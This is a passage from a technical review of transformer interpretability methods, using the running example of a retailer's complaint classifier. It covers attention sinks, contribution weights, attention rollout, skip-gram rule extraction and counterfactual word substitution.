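Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the value vector after the further matrix is applied, and $o_i$ is the output. The middle factor, the relative norm, is the length of the value vector relative to that of the output. The cosine makes the contribution negative if the value vector points away from the output.

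| Token | Attention weight | Relative norm | Cosine with output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.70 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.32 |
| "the" | 0.10 | 2.13 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| "refund" | 0.20 | 6.02 | 0.93 | 1.12 |

Contributions add up to 1, apart from rounding. The contribution of "refund" can exceed 1 because the start token's contribution is negative. The same formula works for a whole layer if $o_i$ is the combined output of all its heads. In that case, if a head adds little to the layer's output, all its tokens get small contributions.

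To test the measure, the researchers ranked the tokens in each text by attention weight, by weight times length, by the same product relative to the layer's output, and by the size of the contribution. They then set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. If a ranking is good, zeroing its top tokens should hurt prediction much more than zeroing its bottom tokens.

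The test covered Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. On mathematics problems, contribution weights did best in both directions for all four models, and raw attention did worst. The results on educational web pages were similar, with a small deviation for DeepSeek-7B. In further tests of knowledge and reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B kept its accuracy after losing more tokens when the tokens to remove were selected using contribution weights.

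These tests protected attention sinks from removal. When the researchers lifted that protection, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. They conclude that attention wrongly ranks sinks as the most critical tokens. But their test treats tokens as important if removing them does damage, and by that standard attention ranked the sinks correctly. A sink can be essential to the model and still carry no information about the particular message, so whether it counts as important depends on whether the question is about how the model runs or what the message says.

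The researchers also measured how well the separate factors predict a token's contribution in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of variation in contribution that each product of factors explained on the web pages.

| Factors | All tokens | First token only | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 5.5 | 7.9 | 44.9 |
| Attention × relative norm | 48.9 | 15.7 | 57.9 |
| Attention × cosine | 30.5 | 61.1 | 83.4 |
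| Relative norm × cosine | 2.0 | 72.5 | 2.1 |

Attention weights are therefore a very poor guide to contribution when the first token is included, and a moderate one when it isn't. For the other tokens, adding direction explains much more of the variation than adding length. Attention weight, length and direction together would explain all of it by definition, so these figures measure how contributions vary within a layer, not which tokens affect the model's answer.

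On average, the first token received 0.708 of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B but accounted for only 0.142 of the contribution. The paper gives the same figures for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so one of the two rows may be a copying mistake. The gap was smaller in a 1-billion-parameter model (0.632 of the attention and 0.243 of the contribution).

### How attention sinks arise

The first token is the usual attention sink in models that predict the next word. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the start token in Llama 405B received almost 80 per cent of the attention for a typical prompt.

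A large part of the reason is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, so irrelevant tokens must receive weight. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that some tasks require a sink, a token that receives much attention and contributes little. In the paper's task, a model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If it gave ordinary tokens much weight at the other positions, it could only output zero by shrinking their value vectors to almost nothing, and then it couldn't output their average at the trigger. A one-layer model that solves the task accurately must therefore put nearly all its attention on the start token whenever there is no trigger.

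The proof also shows that attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1 can solve the task without a sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that language models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks when trained with a version of this attention.

That explains why a sink is useful but not how a model builds one. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the mechanism in the smallest GPT-2 model. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position in the text and adds it to the token's embedding. The sink then forms in three steps:

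1. The feedforward network in the first layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with three extremely large entries.
2. In later layers, the matrices that produce keys turn these entries into a key that points in a similar direction to the query bias, a constant that each head adds to all its queries.
3. Since every query contains this constant, every position gives position 1 a high score, whatever the words mean.

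The researchers checked this on 300 texts of 40 tokens each by changing one part of the model at a time and measuring the average attention weight on position 1.

| Change to GPT-2 | Average weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.563 |
| Blank out the first token's own embedding | 0.561 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
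| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Skip all feedforward networks | 0.283 |
| Set the key weights for the three large entries to zero | 0.367 |
| Set the key weights for three random entries to zero | 0.563 |

The sink depended on the position and hardly at all on the token there. If a complaint classifier built on GPT-2 reads "Refund still not received" without a start token, "Refund" will get heavy attention just because it comes first, which could easily mislead the retailer. The retailer could put "Hello" in front of the message to test whether the attention follows the word or stays with the position.

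Sinks must form differently in other models, because they also occur in models that lack a query bias, position vectors or feedforward networks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Llama and Qwen families, one or two early feedforward networks add extreme values to a few entries of certain tokens' vectors. A rescaling step before each layer then makes these vectors nearly constant, which gives the heads a stable target.

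Sinks also form on tokens other than the start token, so leaving the start token out of an attention map may not remove them all. In the translation model NLLB-200, they form on language tags and punctuation, and *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends filtering out these tokens before analyzing the attention weights. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes weaker sinks in 11 model families. These sinks appear mainly in the middle layers and last for a varying number of layers.

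Fine-tuning has little to do with attention sinks. Gu and colleagues measured the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, the share was 99.0 per cent before instruction tuning and 98.9 per cent after it, and in Mistral 7B it fell from 97.5 to 88.3 per cent. Sinks appeared even when the text was random tokens. A strong column at the start of the fine-tuned classifier's attention map therefore almost certainly comes from the base model.

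### Do sinks store attention or suppress information?

On the passive account, a sink is a token that receives a head's surplus attention. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B were much shorter than those of other tokens, and concluded that sinks store extra attention without contributing to the output. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. The apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to an apostrophe and almost none when it attends to the start token.

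Barbero and colleagues think it is useful for attention heads to be able to do nothing, because many layers of attention would otherwise blend the tokens' vectors until they were hard to tell apart. When they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B if they had removed the start token.

*Contribution Weights* argues that the sink plays an active role by cancelling the combined effect of many small attention weights on irrelevant tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vectors had an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, while the other tokens' value vectors averaged about 0.2 with one another. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) also reports that sinks' value vectors point slightly away from the rest, and finds that they are 3 to 10 times shorter than typical ones.

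The "refund" example shows how the two accounts fit together:

| Version of the example | Length of the head's output |
|---|---|
| No start token, so "refund" gets 0.67 and "the" 0.33 | 1.51 |
| Start token with weight 0.70 and a value vector of zero | 0.45 |
| Start token with weight 0.70 and the value vector (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.33 |

The passive account explains the drop from 1.51 to 0.45, and the active account explains the further drop to 0.33. Most of the reduction is passive with these invented numbers, but a different value vector could change that.

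The accounts make different predictions for very heavy weights. If the sink's value vector were zero, the output would keep shrinking until the sink had all the attention. With the value vector in the example, the output is shortest at a sink weight of about 0.88, where its length is 0.11. At a weight of 1, the length rises to 0.22 because the output is then just the sink's value vector. In real heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers also found that the output was shortest at weights well below 1.

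They also gradually shortened the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30, and the model's predictions got steadily worse. If the token only stored attention, shortening its value vector shouldn't have this effect, so the strictest version of the passive account is probably wrong. But the experiment doesn't show that the value vector serves to cancel irrelevant information, because a model trained with a nearly constant vector added to its outputs would probably do worse without it, whatever the vector's purpose. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that also process sound and video, describes the sink's value vector as this kind of addition, shared by every token's output.

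Different sinks may also do different things. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two groups of sinks in the same image model. Sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Many sinks in the deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and passed the same information to many positions. The two groups had similar attention maps and could be told apart only by their value vectors and outputs. The study covers image models, so sinks in language models may not fall into the same groups.

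*Exploring Attention Attractors in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding for language, that words with little meaning, such as "the", receive heavy attention and collect information from the text before them. A model that puts heavy weight on "the" could therefore be using the earlier part of the message, and the retailer would then lose useful information by ignoring every such word. It is safer to check the length of a token's value vector before dismissing the token.

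Sinks don't seem necessary for good language modelling, since Sun and colleagues suppressed them by changing the models' design and training without making the models worse. But *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that has learned to use a start token can get much worse without it. The retailer can omit the start token from attention plots but should keep it in the model's input.

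### Positions that no longer stand for one word

Even with correct contributions for every head, the retailer might misread them, because the vectors in the higher layers mix information from several words.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in a base BERT model. For each position and layer, they calculated how strongly the vector responded to a small change in each input token and then converted the results into shares that add up to 1.

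| Layer of BERT | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | none |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Less than a third of the vector's sensitivity is to its own token even after one layer. A share of 10.7 per cent is still substantial, because the texts averaged 58 tokens and an even split would give each token under 2 per cent.

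The researchers also trained a simple linear function to recover the original token from its last-layer vector, and it chose the right token from the sentence 93 per cent of the time. So the vector at "refund" in the last layer almost certainly still identifies the word, although most of its content may come from elsewhere.

Brunner and colleagues add a mathematical reason for caution. BERT's heads produce value vectors with 64 entries, so in a text of more than 64 tokens, some value vectors are combinations of others, and infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same output. For a text of 100 tokens, there are at least 35 independent ways to change the weights without changing the head's output. This result is stronger than Jain and Wallace's, which relied on searching for alternative weights, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, because the trained network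 wouldn't necessarily produce those other weights.

Brunner and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. They call the remainder effective attention, and it did not show the peak at the separator token that BERT's ordinary attention has in the middle layers. For texts of fewer than 64 tokens, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention, so the correction would make no difference to most short complaints.

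### What attention rollout repairs

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, designed attention rollout to trace attention in the higher layers back to the original words. The method has to allow for the residual connection, which adds a layer's output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Rollout assumes that half of the new vector comes from attention and half from the old vector at the same position. It then multiplies the adjusted maps together:

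$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Here $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ is the average attention map of the heads in layer $\ell$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which gives every position a weight of 1 on itself. Each entry of $R$ estimates how much of an input token reaches a position in layer $L$.

Take a model that reads from left to right, and suppose its average map for "the refund" has the weights from the example. Suppose also that "the" gives 0.80 to the start token and 0.20 to itself. The adjusted map is then:

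| Position | From start token | From "the" | From "refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "the" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "refund" | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

If the second layer has the same map, the share of "refund" in its own position becomes 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.36. The start token's share becomes 0.35 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.35, or 0.58. This share grows with every layer because the start token can pass information to other tokens but never receives any. After 12 such layers, its share would exceed 99 per cent. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias towards early tokens and advise correcting for it in models of this type.

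They tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer in which every position can attend to every other. The model predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets", where the answer depends on "key". They then replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention, 0.71 with rollout, and 0.70 with attention flow, a variant that treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes.

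This improvement didn't carry over to a fine-tuned model. On a version of DistilBERT trained to judge film reviews, which is much closer to the complaint classifier, the average correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. These are too low for any of the methods to be much use for finding the words that mattered.

### What rollout leaves out

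Rollout uses only attention weights, so it treats a weight of 0.70 on the start token as 70 per cent of what the head passes on. In the "refund" example, the start token's actual contribution was −0.32. Rollout then multiplies the attention maps together, which carries this error into later layers.

The fixed half-and-half split has the same problem. A head that attends mostly to a sink may produce a very short output vector, and the position's old vector then makes up far more than half of the new one. Averaging the heads also gives equal weight to a head that adds almost nothing and a head that contributes most of the layer's output.

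Rollout, like the attention maps it is built from, leaves out the feedforward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout only as a description of how attention spreads information, not as an account of how the model's vectors change.

Finally, rollout gives the same map for every label on a given input, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out in a study of image classifiers. For the message about the broken desk, the retailer would get the same map for both "refund owed" and "faulty goods". A high value for "refund" would suggest that information from the word reached the final vector, but it wouldn't show which of the two labels the word favoured.

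## Which word-pair rules do attention heads follow, and what do example texts hide?

Attention rollout and contribution weights describe what a model did with one text. A rule such as "if 'refund' came earlier and the current word is 'please', make the label 'refund owed' more likely" would cover every text that fits it. Researchers have tried to derive such rules from a model's learned matrices.

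### Where to attend and what to pass on

An attention head does two separate jobs, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It decides which positions to take information from, and it decides what to pass on from them. If $x_i$ is the vector that enters the head at position *i*, the two jobs are

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} (W_Q^{\top} W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

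Here $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and $W_O$ is the matrix that the model then applies to the value vectors. The product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ sets the scores, which determine where the head attends. What an attended token adds depends on $W_O W_V$, so two positions that give "refund" the same attention weight receive the same vector from it.

In a model with one attention layer and no feedforward networks, these products can be turned into two tables. One gives the score between each current token and each earlier token. The other shows which next tokens an attended token makes more or less likely. Combining an entry from each gives a skip-trigram such as "keep … in mind". With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so people can only look at the largest entries.

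The split between the two jobs also causes odd mistakes. Suppose one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The information the head passes on depends only on "keep", so it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the tables. Someone who read only texts that the model had predicted well would probably miss them.

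### Extracting rules from GPT-2

Friedman and colleagues applied the same idea to a complete model, GPT-2 small, using features instead of tokens. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head, with 2,048 features each. For the vectors entering the heads, they used a ready-made autoencoder with 24,576 features. The activity of an output feature at position *t* is then approximately

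$$g_t = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{ti} \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, V(k)\Big), \qquad s_{ti} = \sum_{q,k} f_q(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, A(q,k)$$

where $f_k(x_i)$ is the activity of input feature *k* at position *i*. The value score $V(k)$ measures how strongly feature *k* raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to it. The attention score $A(q,k)$ measures how strongly feature *q* at the current position draws attention to feature *k* at an earlier one. If both scores are high, the pair forms a skip-gram rule: "*k* … *q*" activates the output feature.

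In the first layer, each input vector corresponds to one token, so the rules are easy to read. One feature there was active at "then" in texts such as "If that's his attitude, then". Its highest-scoring pairs included these:

| Earlier token | Value score | Current token | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If" | 0.139 | "then" | 0.132 |
| "If" | 0.139 | "Then" | 0.089 |
| "If" | 0.139 | "you" | 0.088 |
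| "Both" | 0.108 | "én" | 0.076 |

The first pair explains most of the feature's behaviour, and the last is probably useless. "Both" was also paired with features labelled as positions 69 and 81, which the study's 64-token texts apparently never reached, so a pair can have large weights and still have no effect in practice.

Other features need descriptions that list many pairs, any of which can activate the feature. For one feature that responded to texts about cars, the earlier tokens were "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck", and the current tokens included "sober", "cruise" and "seat".

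With 24,576 input features there are about 604 million possible pairs, so the researchers narrowed them down. For each output feature, they took the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 features that attended to it most strongly. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways. The simpler method multiplied the value score by the attention score. The other used gradients to measure how much the output feature's activity in a small set of training texts would change if the pair's attention score changed slightly.

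To test the rules, they took 100 random features from each head and predicted that a feature would be active whenever the text contained at least one of the listed pairs. They tested each feature on the 100 texts where it was most active (150 according to the paper's appendix) and an equal number of random texts where it was inactive.

Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. Ranking the rules by gradient identified more of the texts that activate a feature, and with fewer rules, but also produced more false positives. Features in higher layers needed more rules, and the rules still described them less accurately.

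The test was fairly easy, though. Half the texts were active, so predicting activity every time would give an F1 of 0.67. The inactive texts were random and few would have resembled the active ones, so a rule that wrongly fires on near misses could still do well, as the researchers acknowledge. For the complaint classifier, this would be like testing a "refund" rule on angry demands and messages about sofas, but not on the message about a tax refund.

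### Words that must be absent

Some features respond to a pair of words only if a third word is absent. In the first layer of GPT-2, Friedman and colleagues found a feature normally active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://". It was active in an address at cnbc.com but not in one at twitter.com.

The reason is that "twitter" competes for attention. The attention score between "com" and "twitter" is 0.097, higher than the 0.079 between "com" and "://". But "twitter" has a value score of −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so attending to it does not help activate the feature. Friedman and colleagues call a feature like the one for "twitter" a distractor, and the pattern an absence rule.

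A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose "com" can attend to four tokens. "://" has a score of 2 and a value of 1, and the other three have scores and values of 0. Then "twitter", with a score of 3 and a value of −0.06, replaces one of those three. This keeps the ratio between the values of "twitter" and "://" close to the published one.

| | Weight on "://" | Weight on "twitter" | Sum of weight × value |
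|---|---|---|---|
| Without "twitter" | 0.71 | – | 0.71 |
| With "twitter" | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Of the 0.50 drop in the total, 0.46 comes from "://" losing attention and only 0.04 from the slightly negative value of "twitter". A word can therefore suppress a feature by drawing attention away from another token while contributing almost nothing through its own value, which makes its heavy attention weight especially easy to misread.

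The paper gives several figures for how common distractors are. According to its abstract, over a fourth of features in the first layer have absence rules, while according to its introduction, over a third of skip-gram features there have at least one distractor. These figures don't strictly contradict each other, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Its results section refers to a majority of skip-gram features, which probably means all layers together, since distractors became more common in higher layers.

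All these figures come from the weights. The researchers took one leading pair for each output feature and checked whether any other input feature attracted more attention and had a negative value score. With 24,576 candidates, some will meet that condition without ever mattering. But checking only one pair per feature misses distractors that affect its other pairs. Among real texts that contained a feature's word pair, 5 to 25 per cent also contained the distractor, and the feature was less active in those texts on average.

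For features in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues then found the word that most strongly triggered the distractor and put one to four copies of it in front of texts that contained the pair. Average activity fell further with each copy. This test gives better evidence than the weights alone, although any added word takes some attention and shifts the rest of the text to later positions. Adding the same number of neutral words would show how much of the drop was specific to the distractor.

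### Words that must occur more than once

An attention head can count how often a word occurs, even though softmax turns its scores into shares. Suppose the start token has an exponentiated score of 4, each occurrence of "games" has 1, and all other tokens have almost 0. The total share of attention on "games" is then 1/5 for one occurrence, 2/6 for two, and 3/7 for three. If a feature becomes active only when this share exceeds 0.4, the word must occur at least three times.

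Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature in GPT-2 that seems to follow a counting rule. It tended to be more active when "games" appeared several times. They report only a few examples of such rules, so we can't tell how common these rules are. Counting can also arise when one pair of words promotes a feature, another suppresses it, and the outcome depends on which pair occurs more often.

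A complaint classifier could easily learn something similar. If customers who are owed money tend to write "refund" three times, and those only asking about the returns policy write it once, an attention head that counts the word would help predict the label. The classifier would then miss a customer who asks for a refund but uses the word only once.

### What a list of examples can't show

People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. This works well for finding words that the texts share, but much less well for finding a rule that depends on a word being absent, because nearly every word in the language is missing from any short list of texts.

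Suppose a feature in the complaint classifier responds to "refund … please" unless "tax" came earlier. None of the 50 messages that activate it most contains "tax", but unrelated words such as "giraffe" are missing too. If 5 per cent of all messages with "refund … please" mention tax, 50 of them picked at random have an 8 per cent chance of including no mention. If only 1 per cent mention it, the chance is 61 per cent. With thousands of other words to consider, a reader would hardly notice the absence of "tax".

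Example texts hide counting rules in a similar way. The retailer might notice that "refund" occurs several times in most of the top messages, but those messages may just be longer than average. A more useful list would include messages that contain the right words but don't activate the feature. Skip-gram retrieval has the same weakness. It lists the phrases that the model places nearest to "refund", but not the words that would have moved those phrases elsewhere.

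In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a feature fails to activate on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, they collected 15 text snippets that activated it, had another model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 features that an automated test had rated as easy to interpret, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

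People compared 62 new texts that had failed with the original snippets, without knowing which kind they were looking at, and rated 79 per cent as indistinguishable. They gave 83 per cent of genuine activating texts the same rating, so the failures weren't just due to poor imitation.

About 6 per cent of the apparently clear features had a serious gap. The share could be higher among features that depend on distant words, because Tian and colleagues left out features that stopped responding when the snippets were shortened. Some gaps arise without an absence rule, because a more specific feature is active instead, such as one for algebra in place of one for mathematics.

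Lists can also omit words that activate a feature. *From Input to Output* (2026) put candidate words into fixed sentence templates instead of searching a corpus. For one feature, the programming term "endforeach" was among the two strongest words in all six templates but appeared in none of the stored examples.

Another option is to use no texts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates from the weights how much attention one feature would give another. This avoids corpus biases, such as those behind the false patterns in BERT's neurons. However, the list for "If … then" shows that calculating from the weights can also produce pairs that never matter.

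### Rules for later layers and fine-tuned classifiers

Friedman and colleagues studied only one small base model. The inputs to its later layers already combine several tokens, so a rule there refers to features that need rules of their own. Feedforward networks make these layers even harder to describe with rules, and ignoring those networks gives only an approximate description.

Their method also assumes that the same feature attracts attention and supplies the content. A head that attends to the previous word and outputs whether it is an adjective wouldn't fit, because it finds the word by position but passes on its part of speech. The study didn't compare a base model with a fine-tuned one. To learn whether fine-tuning had added a rule about "refund", the retailer would have to extract rules from both models and match their features.

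Some newer studies cover larger models or fine-tuned ones. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention map from the text. On simple children's stories, the best program for each head overlapped with the real map by an average of 69 per cent in GPT-2 and 79 per cent in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. BERT's heads were harder to describe.

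In the three models that read from left to right, replacing a quarter of the heads' attention maps with the programs' output raised perplexity, a measure of text-prediction error, by as little as 16 per cent. Programs of the wrong type raised it by over 1,000 per cent when only 5 to 10 per cent of the maps had been replaced. But in TinyLlama, switching off the first quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing their maps. Hayes and colleagues think these were mostly heads that attend to a sink, so the programs had little to reproduce.

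The programs also cover only where a head attends, because the model's own value vectors stay in place. The program written for a head was rarely the best fit for it. In GPT-2, a program written for a different head fitted better 96 per cent of the time, so a convincing program is not good evidence of what a head is for.

*How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to the retailer's problem. It converts whole fine-tuned classifiers into logical rules, which can require words to occur together or be absent and can include counts. The converted classifier labeled the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji, as "sadness". "Exhausted" contributed 75 votes for sadness and 19 against joy, through a code it shared with "feel" and "alone".

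Anyone can follow how the converted classifier reached this answer, but it differs from the original. The table compares the converted and original classifiers on tweets labelled with four emotions, using the more accurate of two versions of the method. The word-count model adds up a separate weight for each word or word piece and ignores how they combine.

| Original network | Its accuracy | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of a word-count model | Tweets on which rules and network agree |
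|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 74.7% | 67.7% | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| BERT, first six layers | 80.0% | 71.1% | 63.8% | 75.2% |

The rules and the network disagree on 29 per cent of the tweets for DistilGPT2 and about 25 per cent for BERT. The researchers also fitted the rules only to training examples that the network had classified correctly. That improved accuracy, but it makes the rules a poor guide to the network's mistakes, and the retailer mainly wants to understand the mistake about the broken desk. The study didn't convert the base models, so it can't show which rules came from fine-tuning.

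### Why a head attends to one word and not another

An attention map can show that a model attended to "Sally" before predicting "Sally", but not why it chose that word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a study by the AI company Anthropic. Like Friedman and colleagues, they split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, but they do so for one text at a time and in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

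One text mentioned visiting Aunt Sally and later broke off after the word "Aunt". The heads that mattered for the prediction attended to "Sally" partly because the features there marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that information from the attention-score calculation in 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead.

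In another example, the model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they didn't match. Changing yellow to red only in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer to "No". This is much stronger evidence than an attention map because it links a particular reason for attending to the model's answer.

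The method explains the score of one pair of positions, but the attention weight also depends on all the other scores. In the web-address example, the method would show why "com" gives "://" a high score. To find out why "://" still gets little attention, someone would also have to examine the score of "twitter". Kamath and colleagues say they can't yet find such inhibiting effects automatically.

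*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the scores without a sparse autoencoder and shows how much of a score its features leave unexplained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that its heads use fewer connections, which makes the connections easier to trace. However, the retailer would be inspecting a different model from the one in use.

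*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's main follow-up, a tool for exploring attention heads. One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The examples and the feature pairs both suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers put each year in turn into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

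Another head attended between places, but its top examples showed no clear pattern. The researchers guessed that it attended to the item that didn't belong. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one of them was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

The same head also attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the unrelated word "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had added information about Zambia to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A list of attended words could not have explained this, because the relevant information wasn't in the word "a" itself.

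A head's role in one task can be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues studied a head that picks out the right answer to multiple-choice questions. When Luger and colleagues looked at its strongest examples across general text, none was a multiple-choice question. They think the head finds relevant content for the model to repeat, but they aren't sure. A head that seems to attend to mentions of refunds in customers' messages might likewise have a broader function.

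The public version of HeadVis includes all the heads of Gemma 3 1B, but it doesn't let users type in new sentences, which is how the researchers found the odd-one-out pattern. The researchers also note that they have studied only one pair of tokens at a time, so they can't see behaviour that depends on competition between several earlier tokens. For example, they could miss a head that attends to "refund" unless "tax" is present.

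## How can a suspicion raised by inspection be tested?

Suppose the complaint classifier's attention maps show heavy weights on "refund", and phrases from angry messages have moved into the word's neighbourhood. The retailer suspects that the classifier treats any message containing the word as a complaint. To test this, the retailer needs a prediction that could turn out wrong. If the word is responsible, replacing "refund" in messages that aren't complaints should make the classifier mislabel fewer of them.

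### Replacing "refund" with "invoice"

The retailer collects 200 new messages that contain "refund" but aren't complaints, such as questions about the returns policy. The classifier gives 120 of them (60 per cent) one of the three complaint labels. When the retailer replaces "refund" with "invoice" and changes nothing else, the classifier gives only 30 (15 per cent) a complaint label.

These complaint labels are all mistakes, provided someone has checked that the edited messages still aren't complaints. The choice between the two words changed the decision on at least 90 messages. It may have changed more. For example, 95 messages could have lost a complaint label while 5 gained one, so the retailer should count the changes in both directions. Chance in the selection of messages can't explain a fall this large. If 90 labels changed one way and none the other, the 95 per cent confidence interval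 for the fall runs from about 38 to 52 points.

The reason for the fall is less certain, and a few more substitutions would narrow it down:

- "Invoice" may itself discourage a complaint label, if most training messages with that word were harmless. Other replacements, such as "receipt" and "catalogue", would show whether the result depends on it.
- Perhaps any edit would have changed many labels. Replacing "weekend" with "evening" in messages that contain it gives a baseline.
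- The classifier may respond to the idea of a refund and not to the word. With "reimbursement", the share of complaint labels should then stay near 60 per cent. If it falls to about 15, the word itself matters.

The retailer can also run the test in reverse by adding "refund" to harmless messages about invoices. These tests don't show that the word had its effect through the heavy attention weight, or that fine-tuning created the problem. Even without the word, the classifier still labels 30 messages as complaints, so something else must be causing these errors.

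### Deleting words and rewriting messages

Deletion is simpler than substitution because nobody has to choose a replacement. But it produces texts like "How long do I have to ask for a if the shoes don't fit?", and the classifier may change its label because the sentence is broken. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) examined this in BERT and RoBERTa by replacing words with a marker for an unknown token. On short texts such as single-sentence film reviews, masking just two important words produced vectors far from any that occurred in training.

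One remedy is to fine-tune the model on partly masked texts, as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does, so that such gaps are familiar. The test then masks the most important tokens, say the top 10 per cent, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats this until every token is masked. The ranking counts as faithful only if the model does worse than when random tokens are masked. Recalculating matters because a text may make the same point twice, and "money back" may become the most important phrase once "refund" is masked. But the retailer has to train the classifier this way from the start, so the method can't test one already in use.

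Deleting or substituting a word tests whether it affects the label, while near misses and negations test whether the classifier applies the term correctly. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) recommends that experts take real test examples and make small changes that alter the correct label. For instance, an expert might change "I want a refund" to "I don't want a refund, I want the parcel you owed me on Monday". This is nearly the opposite of an adversarial example, in which the edit changes the model's answer but not the correct one.

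Scoring complete pairs makes the test stricter, because a classifier that labels every message "refund owed" gets half the messages right but never both in a pair. A wrong answer doesn't identify its cause, since the classifier may have overlooked "don't" or relied on "refund". A good score doesn't prove much either. The contrast-set paper treats it as an upper bound on how well the model distinguishes between labels, because the experts can only include the cases they thought of.

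### Disabling heads and replacing activations

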